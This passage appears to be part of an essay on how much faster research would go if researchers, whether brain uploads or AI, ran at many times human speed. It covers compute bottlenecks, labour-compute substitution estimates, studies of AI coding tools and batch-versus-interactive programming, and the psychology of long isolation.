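AutomatedCorp represents a lab whose staff run at 50x speed, so they have 50 years to work in one calendar year. SlowCorp would surely achieve much less in its week than NormalCorp in its year. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp would need at most a tenth of its year to match SlowCorp's whole output. The step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp is about as large as the step from SlowCorp to NormalCorp, or larger. Anyone who thinks that losing so much speed and staff would severely slow a lab should therefore expect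 gaining them to help about as much, unless today's researchers happen to be at the point where more thinking stops being useful. On this reasoning, AutomatedCorp should progress at least ten times faster than NormalCorp, and their best guess is about 20 times faster.

Greenblatt and Lifland defend the symmetry by imagining aliens who think 50 times more slowly than people do but have the same computers. People know from their own case that the aliens would gain a lot from a 50-fold speedup, though some of the aliens would no doubt predict that computing power would hold them back. Greenblatt and Lifland see no particular reason why the gains should stop at human speed.

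They did allow for one difference between the two steps. Because the parallelisation penalty is heavier in a larger company, they gave AutomatedCorp 50 times as many people as NormalCorp, but NormalCorp only five times as many as SlowCorp. With an exponent of 0.7 for the smaller companies and 0.3 for the larger ones, each step changes effective labour by a factor of about three, before counting the changes in speed and quality.

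Another difference, which is harder to remove, is that reducing the amount of thinking could do much more harm than adding to it would do good, if today's labs have about the right balance of researchers and chips. Similarly, a farmer with plenty of land would grow far less wheat with 100 times less water, but would gain little from 100 times more than she needs. Greenblatt and Lifland reply that the balance can't be so delicate, because the computing power used in AI research grew more than ten-million-fold in the 12 years after AlexNet, a landmark 2012 image-recognition program, and both researchers and chips stayed useful throughout.

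A reader answered that this growth was gradual, so researchers had time to adapt. SlowCorp has 625,000 chips for each researcher, and nobody today would know what to do with them. It couldn't complete an ordinary large training run, which takes longer than a week. If researchers had always worked under such conditions, they would have found ways to train models in a day and automate much of the routine testing. SlowCorp does badly partly because its staff are slow and few, and partly because it has to use methods developed for other conditions. Only the first reason is relevant to AutomatedCorp. The fair comparison is with a company that has always been slow, and the reader admitted having no idea how fast such a company would progress. This objection doesn't change the direction of the argument, but it removes most of the support for the number 20.

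Others doubted that total computing power is the right thing to hold equal. If labs learn mainly from experiments close in size to the largest models, the relevant measure is how many of those experiments they can run. That number has not grown ten-million-fold, because the largest models have grown too. The post's defenders suggested that AutomatedCorp could avoid this limit by aiming for a smaller model. They estimated that training the final model with 1,000 times less computing power would set the company back by a little over four years of progress in algorithms. A company that learned many times faster at the smaller scale might soon make up that loss.

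AutomatedCorp's staff are faster, more numerous and better than NormalCorp's, and the estimate of 20 covers all three changes. Their 50x speed also includes a factor of three for working around the clock. An AI system could therefore reach it by thinking at about 17x human speed, but an upload who slept and took weekends off would have to think at about 50x.

### A formula for labour and computing

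Economists often describe production with a formula in which one input can partly replace another. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, applies it to AI in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). Let $L$ be the amount of research labour and $K$ the amount of experiment compute, both equal to 1 today. If the two inputs have equal weight, the pace of progress is

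$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}L^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

The parameter $\rho$ describes how well labour and computing can replace each other. When it is below zero, neither can fully make up for a shortage of the other. If computing stays at 1 and labour grows without limit, $L^{\rho}$ approaches zero and progress approaches a ceiling of $2^{-1/\rho}$ times today's pace, which is 32 times for $\rho = -0.2$. With the same $\rho$, the 900-fold labour in the interviews would give about 10 times today's pace, or about 6 times if the 30 copies of each person are subject to a parallelisation exponent of 0.4.

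The next table shows what the formula gives for a whole lab that speeds up, with no copies and no extra experiment compute.

| $\rho$ | Lab at 30x | Lab at 1,000x | Lab at 1,000,000x | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5x | 32x | 1,000x | None |
| −0.2 | 4.1x | 10x | 24x | 32x |
| −0.4 | 3.2x | 4.9x | 5.6x | 5.7x |
| −1 | 1.9x | 2.0x | 2.0x | 2x |

The last row is Amdahl's law with a waiting share of one half. Values of $\rho$ closer to zero describe researchers who can replace some of their experiments with thought. The dispute about $\rho$ is therefore a numerical version of Kelly and Yudkowsky's dispute, limited to one field.

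Economic studies, mostly of industries such as manufacturing, estimate $\rho$ at about −1.2 to −0.15, which corresponds to ceilings from 2x to about 100x. Davidson argues that these estimates are too pessimistic for AI, and that $\rho$ probably lies between −0.2 and 0. One of his reasons is that the studies usually cover small changes, in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, so applying them to a thousandfold change is "truly heroic".

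He also draws on an idea from the economist Charles Jones. A factory that suddenly gets twice as many workers can't use them well, because they have to share the same machines. Over the years its managers reorganize the work and the shortage of machines matters less, so long-run estimates of $\rho$ are closer to zero. Fast researchers might do the reorganizing in days or weeks, in which case the long-run estimates would apply to them even over short periods.

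Advances in AI research can also reduce the computing power that further experiments need. When researchers find a training method that is twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many trials of the same quality on the same chips. Discoveries in biology don't usually increase the number of experiments a lab can run in this way.

Some of Davidson's other reasons apply less well to uploads. He points out that the economic studies measure the effect of adding workers, whereas AIs doing research would also become smarter. He cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would go six times faster if everyone at a lab were as good as its best employee. A lab could get this gain from uploads by copying its best people, but the gain would come from its choice of people, not their speed.

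He also rejects low values of $\rho$ because they imply low ceilings. He finds a ceiling below 10x implausible, and even one below 30x doubtful, given all the things a lab could do with unlimited thinking. But the formula was supposed to estimate the ceiling, so if intuition about the ceiling determines $\rho$, the formula adds little to that intuition.

One reader objected to the formula by imagining a single slow researcher, Bob, with all of today's computers. If $\rho$ were −0.4, Bob could calculate that billions of brilliant colleagues would speed up progress only about sixfold, which is absurd, since today's labs progress far more than six times faster than Bob would. Davidson replied that Bob would already have far more computing than he could use, so he would have no reason to start from equal weights for researchers and computing. Today's labs, by contrast, are short of both good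 researchers and chips, and pay heavily for each. But Davidson accepted that the formula fits history badly. By the reader's estimate, computing for AI experiments grew about a hundred-million-fold in 13 years, while the number of researchers grew perhaps a few thousandfold. If neither could replace the other, the extra computing would have become nearly worthless by now.

### What counts as an experiment?

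The second input could instead be the number of experiments near the size of the largest models, which Davidson thinks has probably fallen a little in ten years. If so, this would remove the objection from history but also bring back the ceiling.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to settle the matter in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, when computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The more easily computing and researchers can replace each other, the more computing per employee a company should buy in response. The elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$, measures this response, and $\rho = 1 - 1/\sigma$. If $\sigma$ is above 1, there is no ceiling on the speedup.

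They found $\sigma = 2.58$ when they counted raw computing power, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. When they allowed for the growing size of the largest models, they found $\sigma = -0.10$. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that labour can't replace near-frontier experiments at all. The estimates differ because a unit of computing became cheaper, while an experiment close to the size of the largest model became more expensive.

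With equal weights, a lab whose researchers ran 1,000 times faster would make progress about 330 times faster under the first estimate. Under the second, it would gain nothing unless it could also run more large experiments.

Neither number deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 observations, one for each company in each year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most of these, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much for research as for training. In effect, this assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, although that number is one of the inputs they wanted to study. The estimate that OpenAI puts nine-tenths of its research computing into experiments may use different definitions, but it suggests that the split is poorly known. Both results could be wrong if the split shifted over the ten years, though a constant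 error in it would not affect them. A year later, writing with Cunningham and colleagues, Whitfill and Wu described their own findings as inconclusive.

The question was still open in October 2026. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes that a shortage of compute for experiments could hold back AI progress, but leaves this out of its model and studies only the question of when AI labour can replace human labour.

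Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could get a better answer by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and computing and seeing which made more difference. This would be expensive, so they also propose using AI workers in place of people, or asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### What happened when coding got faster

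Many companies have sped up one part of their work, though no lab has run its people at 30 times normal speed. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a website where people store code and work on it together. It matched each programmer who began using an AI tool with a similarly active programmer in the same week a year earlier, when such tools were less common. The table compares programmers' output with the full range of tools, including AI agents that work on their own, to output without the tools.

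| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8x |
| Requests to add changes to a project ("pull requests") | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

The gain from AI tools shrinks at every stage between writing code and giving people a finished program. Commits rose by 180%, but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to work that people still do at their old speed, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the AI tools' output and the human effort that follows, so one is a poor replacement for the other. In four app marketplaces, they found more new apps in most of them but no increase in how much people used new apps in their first three months.

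This study covers ordinary programmers, who chose when to start using AI, and it leaves out most software that companies write for internal use. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one company's internal records and covers 802 of its developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to double the number of pull requests they completed each month, using AI tools with no spending limit.

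The company nearly reached the target in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by only about 12% when they first used AI, then kept growing with practice. Longer working time explained at most a fifth of the increase, and the new pull requests were larger than the old ones, so developers were not simply splitting their work into smaller pieces. Most of the gain was in newer parts of the company's code, with very little in the oldest.

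Meanwhile the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automatic reviewers took over much of the checking, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. Developers did not have to undo more changes than before, though some software problems take longer than a few months to appear. He and colleagues also warn that pull request counts are only a rough guide to productivity, particularly once managers make them a target.

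AI companies report larger gains. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and in an internal survey its staff estimated a roughly fourfold productivity gain from an early version of its Claude Mythos model. A survey of technical workers by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues, who collected these figures, think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high.

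Cunningham and colleagues then ask whether AI tools speed up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They measure progress with an index that combines many AI tests. By their rough calculation, each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive for that acceleration to continue. Claude models gained 16 points between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8. Even if researchers became four times as productive over that period, the gain was only about 9% per point. With the twofold gain in METR's survey, it would be about 4%. The gain per point seems to be growing, and they don't rule out that it will pass 15% soon.

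Even an accurate fourfold figure would not settle how much faster research would go if researchers ran far faster than that. Putting $L = 4$ into the labour-and-compute formula gives a pace of 2.0x for $\rho = 0$, 1.9x for $\rho = -0.2$ and 1.6x for $\rho = -1$. Measurements of AI progress are far too crude to separate these, but for a lab running at 1,000,000x, the same values of $\rho$ give 1,000x, 24x and 2x. Coding tools have so far tested only small speedups, where the predictions are nearly the same.

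### From AI tools to sped-up people

A programmer with an AI agent is a person at normal speed with one very fast assistant. This reverses the case of the lone fast biologist among slow colleagues, because here the person holds up the work. In a lab where everyone ran at 30x, the reviewers would speed up as much as the programmers. The review queue that He and colleagues observed would not get longer, and the losses that Demirer and colleagues found between writing and releasing code would mostly disappear, at least until the work reached slow customers. On this point the measurements understate what a sped-up lab could do.

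In another respect they may overstate it, because most of the interviewed researchers saw waiting for long experiments as the main obstacle, and ordinary programming involves little of that.

AI systems also improve as the research succeeds. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers in 64% of Anthropic's comparisons, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. A lab of AI researchers that discovers a better training method can use it to produce better researchers, and forecasts of runaway progress depend on this loop. The same discovery would not make an uploaded researcher any smarter, so her lab would get a one-time gain from its fast staff and would accelerate further only by running them faster or giving them better AI tools.

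An uploaded researcher would also use far more of the computing power needed for experiments than an AI researcher would. Greenblatt and Lifland imagine an AI researcher that runs at 50x on about ten H100s. If a human brain at normal speed takes an estimated 20,000 GPUs, one upload at 50x would take about a million. NormalCorp's ten million chips could run ten such uploads, with none left for experiments.

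## What would a fast researcher do while waiting for results?

While an upload who runs on a million chips waits for a result, her lab could pause her and use the chips to run the experiment or another upload. She could also keep working, on the same project or on others.

Suppose each round of a project needs one day of thought followed by a one-week test. A person at normal speed finishes a round in eight days. A researcher running at 1,000x does the thinking in 86 seconds of ordinary time, then waits 19 years by her own clock for the test to finish.

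### Thinking ahead

She might spend the wait refining her theory and planning the next test. If a researcher at normal speed plans the next test while the current one runs, each round takes seven days instead of eight. The fast researcher saves only 86 seconds a week by doing the same, because that is all the time she would need to plan the test after the result came in. Her extra years of thought help only if they lead to a better test or to fewer tests.

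She could also prepare for results she doesn't have yet. If each test has ten possible results and each plan takes a day of thought, planning for every sequence of up to three results takes 1,110 subjective days, which she can fit into 27 hours. Adding a fourth result takes the total to 30 subjective years, or 11 calendar days. By then the first result has arrived and made nine-tenths of the plans useless. But she can use even a rough plan to identify which cells and chemicals the likely follow-up tests need. If she orders them early, the lab doesn't have to wait for deliveries between rounds.

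### Pausing and slowing down

Her lab could instead save the state of her simulated brain, stop the simulation, and restart it when the result arrives. To her, the result would seem to come as soon as she finished designing the test.

She would then complete 52 rounds a year, compared with 46 for the person who doesn't plan ahead. This 14% gain is the maximum under Amdahl's law when waiting takes up seven-eighths of the time. She would experience only 52 days in the year, so she would do much less thinking than someone at normal speed. Pausing spares her the experience of waiting, but she gives up her speed-up while she is paused.

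Pausing also spreads her working life over more calendar time. If she thought for one subjective day each calendar week and paused for the rest, a working life of 300 subjective years would last about 2,100 calendar years instead of a few months.

A paused mind still takes up memory, so to free the chips, the lab would have to copy her brain to cheaper storage and load it again later. At one terabyte per second, loading 1 to 3 petabytes takes 17 to 50 minutes, enough time for her to do 12 to 35 days of thinking. This delay hardly matters if the test takes a week, but it wouldn't be worthwhile for a ten-minute test, because loading alone would take longer than the test.

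She could also slow down without stopping. At normal speed, she could talk to the technicians and watch them work. At one twenty-first of normal speed, the week would feel like an eight-hour night. Very slow speeds are almost the same as pausing. Grace calculates that at Hanson's middle estimate for the slowest economical speed, someone running since the beginning of the universe would have experienced about a year. A week-long test would last 60 microseconds for such a person, far too short for a thought.

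Short checks might be more useful than either. If the lab woke her once an hour for an hour of her own time, each check would take 3.6 seconds of ordinary time, and she would live through one week during the test. If the test failed on the first day, she could stop it within the hour and save the other six days.

Pausing works badly for a fast researcher if her colleagues keep running. At 1,000x, they would live through 19 years during a one-week pause, and she would come back to a field she no longer knew. A fast team would probably have to pause, or at least slow down, together.

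### Lending her computer to the experiment

When an experiment is a computation, the chips that run the researcher can shorten the wait. Suppose an AI lab owns 1.1 million GPUs and uses a million of them to run one researcher at 50x speed. The other 100,000 run her experiments, and each test takes 11 days. If the lab pauses her during a test and uses every chip, the test takes one day, as long as the work divides evenly among them.

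The lab would now complete nearly 11 times as many rounds a year. She would lose the 550 days she could have spent thinking during each 11-day wait. But one day of her thought uses 20,000 GPU-days, and the test uses 1.1 million. Thinking takes up less than 2% of the computing in each round, so making her faster would achieve very little.

Few experiments would divide this neatly, and many are too small to use a million chips. If she is waiting for cells to grow, her chips can't speed up the growth, though the lab could rent them out.

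### Working on thousands of projects

A researcher who doesn't want to pause can work on another project while the test runs. The person at normal speed designs a test for a new project each day. The first result is ready on the ninth day, so he can work without a break by rotating among eight projects.

If a round needs $T$ days of thought and a test of $W$ days, a mind with speed-up factor $s$ can keep this many projects going:

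$$N = 1 + \frac{sW}{T}$$

If each round of a project takes one day of thought at normal speed and a seven-day test, a researcher running at 1,000x needs 7,001 projects to stay busy. She gets 1,000 results per calendar day, compared with one for a normal-speed researcher who also has enough projects to stay busy. But each project moves only 14% faster. A project that needs 20 rounds takes her 140 days instead of 160.

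She would also find it very hard to remember what she was doing. His one-week wait between rounds of a project would be 19 subjective years for her, and she would work on 7,000 other projects in that time. She would have to rely on her notes. If rereading them took a day of her time, each round would take two of her days, so she could keep only 3,501 projects going and would get 500 results per calendar day.

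She would probably run out of good ideas too. Suppose her second-best project is worth half as much as her best, her third-best a third as much, and so on. Then 7,001 projects are worth only 3.5 times as much as the best eight. The real decline could be gentler or steeper and would differ between fields, but she would start with the projects she thought most promising.

The laboratory might be the tightest limit on a fast researcher. Malina puts the cheapest full round of a mouse experiment at about $1,000 and says that most interesting experiments in biology take at least a week of labour. At those rates, a researcher at 1,000x who started 1,000 tests a day would spend a million dollars a day. She would have 7,000 tests running at any time and need about 7,000 technicians or robots. If her laboratory had room for only 70 tests at once, she could already keep it full at 10x, and running her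 at 1,000x would produce no more results.

### Taking turns

The lab could avoid the memory problem by making 7,001 copies of her, one for each project, and running one at a time. Each copy would think for a day, start a test, and pause until the result came in, while the computer ran the others. She would remember her project as well as when she paused, because for her no time would have passed. In general, the lab would run whichever copy had the most useful thinking to do.

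Storing 7,001 brains at 1 to 3 petabytes each takes 7 to 21 exabytes, unless the lab can store only the differences between copies. Each copy runs for 86 seconds at a time, so the next one has to load within that time, which requires 12 to 35 terabytes per second.

| Arrangement | Results per calendar week | Time each mind lives through per week | Felt wait for each result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal speed, one project | 0.9 | 1 week | 1 week |
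| Normal speed, 8 projects | 7 | 1 week | 1 week |
| 1,000x, one project, pausing | 1 | 1 day | None |
| 1,000x, 7,001 projects | 7,000 | 19 years | 19 years |
| 7,001 copies taking turns at 1,000x | 7,000 | 1 day | None |

The lab could also choose a middle option and give each copy 20 projects, which would require only 350 copies. Each copy would work 20 days in a row and then pause, so she would return to every project after about three weeks of her own time. Most scientists could probably manage that, and she would notice connections between her projects that 20 separate copies might miss.

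### Programmers who had to wait

Nobody has studied how much waiting harms the work of researchers who live through 19 years between tests, but in the 1960s many programmers waited hours to find out whether a program worked. They handed it to an operator, who ran it in a batch with other people's programs and returned the results later. Newer "time-sharing" systems let many people type commands into the same computer and get answers quickly.

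*Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programing Performance* (Sackman, Erikson and Grant, 1966) described two experiments on how much difference waiting for results made. In the first the paper's subjects were 12 professionals with an average of seven years' experience. Each debugged two programs, one that worked out algebraic equations and one that found the way through a maze. They had direct access to the computer for one of the programs and had to wait two hours after every run for the other.

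The other experiment involved nine trainees. In the slower condition, they had to log out after every run and queue for a terminal, usually for some minutes.

| Program | Who debugged it | Average hours with direct access | Average hours with waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | Professionals | 34.5 | 50.2 |
| Maze | Professionals | 4.0 | 12.3 |
| Sorting | Trainees | 0.7 | 4.7 |
| Cube puzzle | Trainees | 9.2 | 13.6 |

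People were faster with direct access in all four cases, but the professionals' hours include time spent waiting. The gap for the maze program equals about four two-hour waits, and the gap for the algebra program about eight. The waits alone could explain both gaps, even if waiting had no effect on how well people thought.

The trainees' results are more interesting because the gap was considerably larger than the time they spent queuing. Sackman and colleagues suggested that a programmer with constant access to the computer doesn't have to "warm up" and remember the whole problem again. Warming up would be far worse for a researcher with 7,001 projects. But the suggestion is based on results from only nine people, and a difference this large would turn up by chance about 13% of the time.

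The professionals' results are also shaky. The slowest of them spent 170 hours on the algebra program, and must have been in the group that waited, because the scores with direct access vary too little to include that figure. Without that person, the waiting group's average falls from 50 hours to 26, which is less than the average with direct access. A fair comparison, though, would leave out the slowest person in both groups. Prechelt (1999), in *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, found in the raw data that one very slow person usually accounted for the widest differences within a group. Three of the 12 professionals had also chosen to work in assembly language, which is much closer to the machine's own instructions, and two of those three were the slowest of all.

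The computer scientist Butler Lampson pointed out in *A Critique of "An Exploratory Investigation of Programmer Performance"* that the direct-access system in the professionals' experiment was so crude that changing one line could take 10 or 15 minutes at the terminal, compared with about 10 seconds on a better system. The experiment therefore compared long waits with shorter ones, and may have understated the value of quick answers. He also objected that nobody had measured what happens as the waiting time changes, so the results can't be used to predict the effects of other waiting times.

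In a much larger experiment, 415 US Air Force cadets took equally long to solve standard class problems with batch processing and time-sharing, though most preferred time-sharing (Sackman, 1973, *Real-World Experimentation Comparing Time-Sharing and Batch Processing in Teaching Computer Science*). They used the same computer and language in both cases. Batch processing was easier for beginners with well-defined problems, and time-sharing was easier for skilled users with open-ended ones. Research is mostly skilled work on open-ended problems, which is some reason to think that researchers would be among the people who suffer from waiting.

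### Waits of seconds and minutes

A short wait can help. Seven, Boehm and Watson (1971), in *A Study of User Behavior in Problemsolving with an Interactive Computer*, gave 20 people a planning problem to solve on a computer, and locked 12 of them out for a while after each set of results. People with a five-minute lockout did better work in less time than people with free access. An eight-minute lockout disrupted the work, especially for experienced users. The groups were too small for the exact figures to mean much, but some users with free access apparently felt pressure to try the next thing before they had thought about the last one.

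For routine commands, even a wait of a few seconds may be too long. IBM engineers Doherty and Thadhani reported in a company brochure from the early 1980s that programmers completed about 180 commands an hour when the computer took three seconds to respond, and 371 when it took 0.3 seconds. The time per command fell from 20 seconds to 9.7. The computer's faster response accounts for only 2.7 seconds of that saving. The rest came from the programmers, who needed less time before typing the next command. Doherty and Thadhani explain that people hold a short sequence of actions in mind and have to rebuild it if a delay interrupts them.

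The brochure also describes a programming team in Portsmouth, England, whose computer's response time fell from 2.3 seconds to 0.84. The team finished its project with 39% less labour than the managers had expected, and with fewer than half as many faults as in an earlier project. But IBM sold the computers that made fast responses possible. The team also had new individual terminals, and no comparison team did the same project at the old speed.

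In his 1984 review *Response Time and Display Rate in Human Performance with Computers*, Shneiderman writes that people plan their next steps while they wait for a computer, but can hold new information in short-term memory for only about 15 to 30 seconds, so a long delay makes them forget part of the plan. If the computer answers very fast, they may hurry to keep up and plan carelessly. He therefore suspects that there is a best response time for each person and task, but calls this a conjecture that needs more data.

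An upload would presumably care about how long a response feels to her. If a computer took 0.3 seconds to answer, the wait would feel like five minutes to a researcher running at 1,000x. That is as long as the lockout that improved people's planning, but far too long for typing commands. To give her the quick responses that IBM recommended, the computer would have to answer in less than a thousandth of a second. Pausing can make the wait feel shorter, but the computer would still take just as long to answer, so a day of work with thousands of small commands would take much more calendar time than her thinking alone.

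### Does slow feedback weaken effort?

People may also try less hard when they expect to wait for the outcome. Keri Kettle and Gerald Häubl of the University of Alberta tested this on students who had to give a four-minute talk for a course. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Motivation by Anticipation*, classmates rated each talk from 0 to 10, and the average counted towards the student's grade. Kettle and Häubl told each volunteer in advance when the grade would arrive, which was randomly set between the same day and 17 days later.

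National Geographic's *Quicker feedback for better performance* (2010) reports that the experiment involved 271 students. According to Time, those who expected the quickest feedback scored in the 60th percentile on average, and those who expected the slowest scored in the 40th. Students who didn't take part scored around the 50th percentile however long they had to wait. When the volunteers predicted their own grades, those who expected quick feedback guessed too low, while those who expected a long wait guessed too high.

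Kettle and Häubl explain the result by suggesting that a bad grade feels more threatening when it is close, and that the threat makes people work harder. Because the delays were random, this is fairly good evidence that the expected date mattered for these talks. But it was a single experiment, and percentiles only rank students, so the difference in quality may have been small. A student preparing one short talk is also in a very different position from a scientist who has worked on the same question for years. For a fast researcher, the overconfidence may matter more than the loss of effort, since she could spend 19 years getting attached to a theory before she sees the test result that refutes it.

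Temporal motivation theory, which the psychologists Piers Steel and Cornelius König proposed in 2006, puts the effect of delay into a formula:

$$\text{motivation} = \frac{\text{expectancy} \times \text{value}}{1 + \text{impulsiveness} \times \text{delay}}$$

Expectancy is how likely a person thinks she is to succeed, and value is how much she wants the reward. Impulsiveness is how strongly delay reduces her motivation. If impulsiveness is 0.1 per day, a figure chosen only for illustration, a one-week delay reduces her motivation to 59% of what it would be with an immediate reward, and a 7,000-day delay reduces it to about 0.14%.

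The second figure is hard to believe. People plant orchards, save for pensions and spend decades on a single mathematical problem, partly because they enjoy the work or get smaller rewards along the way. The formula may describe choices over days and weeks reasonably well but fail at 19 years.

It is also unclear whether impatience depends on calendar time or subjective time, since the two have been nearly the same for everyone who has ever lived. If impatience comes from processes in the brain, it should follow subjective time, because those processes would speed up and pause with the rest of the mind. A researcher who paused her mind after starting a test would then expect the result straight away, much as some of Kettle and Häubl's students expected a grade the same day. She might still care about the calendar delay for other reasons, such as a patient waiting for the drug.

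Pausing the researcher would prevent forgetting more reliably. If the lab saved the electrical activity in her brain as well as the connections, she would resume the same thought with even her short-term memory intact, and wouldn't need to reread anything.

She might also learn faster from her mistakes. Malina cites the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who found that people develop reliable intuitions when feedback is quick and clear. A biologist at normal speed with one project sees about 46 results in a year. If the fast researcher paused during every test, she would see 365 results in each subjective year, each one the day after she designed the test. She would gain experience eight times faster by her own clock, but that subjective year would take seven calendar years.

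If she worked on 7,001 projects without pausing, she would also see a result every day, but each would answer a question she asked 19 years earlier.

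## Would people stay motivated through very long stretches of subjective time?

An emulated researcher running at 1,000x normal speed gets through a forty-year career in about two weeks of calendar time. She need not suffer the diseases of an ageing body, but she still has to live through the forty years. She may be lonely, because her friends at normal speed have aged only two weeks and can hardly talk to her. She may lose interest in the work, or in being alive. Or she may stay just as motivated but become so inflexible in her thinking that a younger researcher does the job better. Good company would help with loneliness but would do little to make her thinking more flexible.

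### Small crews in long isolation

Nobody has studied people isolated by thinking faster than everyone else. The closest evidence comes from crews who live for months with the same few colleagues and little outside contact.

Concordia is a French-Italian research station 1,000 kilometres inland in Antarctica, and nobody can get in or out during the winter. Sandal, van de Vijver and Smith (2018), in *Psychological Hibernation in Antarctica*, gave monthly questionnaires to 27 people from two winter crews during their stays of about ten months. By midwinter the crews felt less positive and were doing less to manage stress, whether by tackling problems head-on, relaxing, avoiding problems or comforting themselves. Sandal and colleagues had expected avoidance to rise. They suggest that the crews went into a kind of mental hibernation, which may have helped them cope.

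Among 27 people wintering in Antarctica, distress stayed low throughout, and positive mood recovered in the last five months. Active problem-solving showed almost no upward trend over those months, which is worrying for anyone hoping to do research in such conditions. However, nine of them had returned after wintering there before.

Mild symptoms seem to be far more common than serious ones. *Antarctica challenges the new horizons in predictive, preventive, personalized medicine* reports that 95% of the team at a Ukrainian station had symptoms such as poor sleep, headaches or low mood during the winter, compared with half in other seasons. But *Investigation of risk factors associated with the development of depressive symptoms* cites a rate of 5.2% for psychiatric disorders during long Antarctic stays.

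Much of this may come from the polar environment rather than from isolation. Polar crews live in darkness for months, and the cold changes their thyroid hormones. *Living on the edge* reports that the thin air at Concordia disturbs sleep more than the seasons do. An upload would have none of these problems. But some psychologists think that people flag in the third quarter of any long stay, when they realise how much of it is left, and that could happen to an upload too. At Concordia the third quarter falls in midwinter, so the study can't separate this effect from the effects of darkness and cold.

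The Mars-500 experiment isolated six men for 520 days without the difficulties of a polar winter. They lived in a sealed 550-cubic-metre facility in Moscow, simulating a flight to Mars and back, with delays on their messages for most of the time. *Psychological and Behavioral Changes during Confinement in a 520-Day Simulated Interplanetary Mission* (Basner, Dinges and colleagues, 2014) reports that weekly tests found no slump in the third quarter of the mission. Nobody quit, and the average depression score was 2.2 out of 100.

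The men differed a great deal, though. One reported some symptoms of depression in 93% of weeks, although they amounted to mild or moderate depression in only eight weeks out of 74. Another developed insomnia and made 64% of the crew's lapses on a test of attention. A third drifted onto a 25-hour day, and a fourth began sleeping partly in the daytime. Only two men showed no disturbance. The man who reported depression had scored lowest, before the mission, on a test of how much people try to make a good impression, so some of the others may have had symptoms they didn't report.

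The crew reported 41 conflicts with mission control and only eight among themselves. This may be the most relevant result for a fast team, which would also depend on managers who answer slowly and don't share its daily life.

At 1,000x, 520 days pass in twelve and a half hours, so the longest of these studies covers only the first half-day of a fast researcher's calendar year. Problems may take a while to appear. *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System* reports that an earlier group of six spent 105 days in the Moscow facility with no change in their stress levels or sleep patterns. Nobody knows what ten or fifty years would do. The crews had also trained beforehand and knew when they would go home. But an upload would be better off in other ways, since she could live in spacious virtual surroundings and return to normal speed when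 she had had enough.

### Taking company along

These crews had each other for company, but a researcher running at 1,000x on her own would be closer to a prisoner in solitary confinement. The obvious remedy is to speed up other people with her.

Like Moravec, Hutter (2012) argues in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that people in a virtual society would notice no change in their own lives if they and everything around them sped up together. Hutter also considers uploads who run at different speeds, and notes that the faster ones would see society progress more slowly.

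This answer works better for a whole society than for a team. The men in Mars-500 also had colleagues at their own speed, and only two of the six came through undisturbed. If six uploads ran at 1,000x, a daily newspaper would reach them every 2.7 subjective years, and one year's new films and novels would have to last them 1,000 subjective years. A town of 1,000 uploads might produce enough news, jokes and disagreements of its own, but if each upload needed 20 million GPUs, the town would need 20 billion.

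Visits home would be awkward too. If a researcher slowed down to spend a four-hour evening with her parents, her colleagues would live through five and a half months before she came back. To avoid this, the whole team would have to take the same evening off. But a fast upload could finish a forty-year career and go home to a family only two weeks older, while someone who lived for centuries at normal speed would outlive everyone she had grown up with.

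### Would she run out of reasons to go on?

The best-known argument that a very long life would become unbearable is in "The Makropulos Case" (1973), by the philosopher Bernard Williams. The title comes from a play by Karel Čapek about Elina Makropulos, whose father tried an elixir of life on her. At 342 she finds everything joyless, refuses to take more, and dies.

Williams's argument goes roughly like this:

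1. People want some things only on the assumption that they will be alive. Lecture notes from Pomona College give breathing, a good night's sleep and freedom from pain as examples. Williams calls these desires *conditional*.
2. People also want to stay alive *for* certain things, such as finishing a proof or seeing a child grow up. Williams calls these desires *categorical*. Someone who has none left has no reason to go on.
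3. A person's character limits what she can care about in this way. If her character stays the same, a long enough life will use up all her categorical desires.
4. She will then be bored in a way that a new hobby can't cure, because nothing is left that matters to someone like her.
5. She could escape by becoming a different sort of person. But then she may have no reason *now* to look forward to that person's life, since it wouldn't fulfil anything she currently wants.

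Williams concludes that an endless life would be either intolerable or not one that she has any reason to hope for.

Most critics attack the third step. In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994), the philosopher John Martin Fischer distinguishes pleasures that exhaust themselves, like climbing a mountain to prove that you can, from repeatable ones, like good food or music. Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises his argument that repeatable pleasures could last forever if people spaced them out properly instead of pursuing them obsessively. *Kierkegaard on the Desirability of Immortality* (2024) likewise doubts that people need new experiences to avoid boredom.

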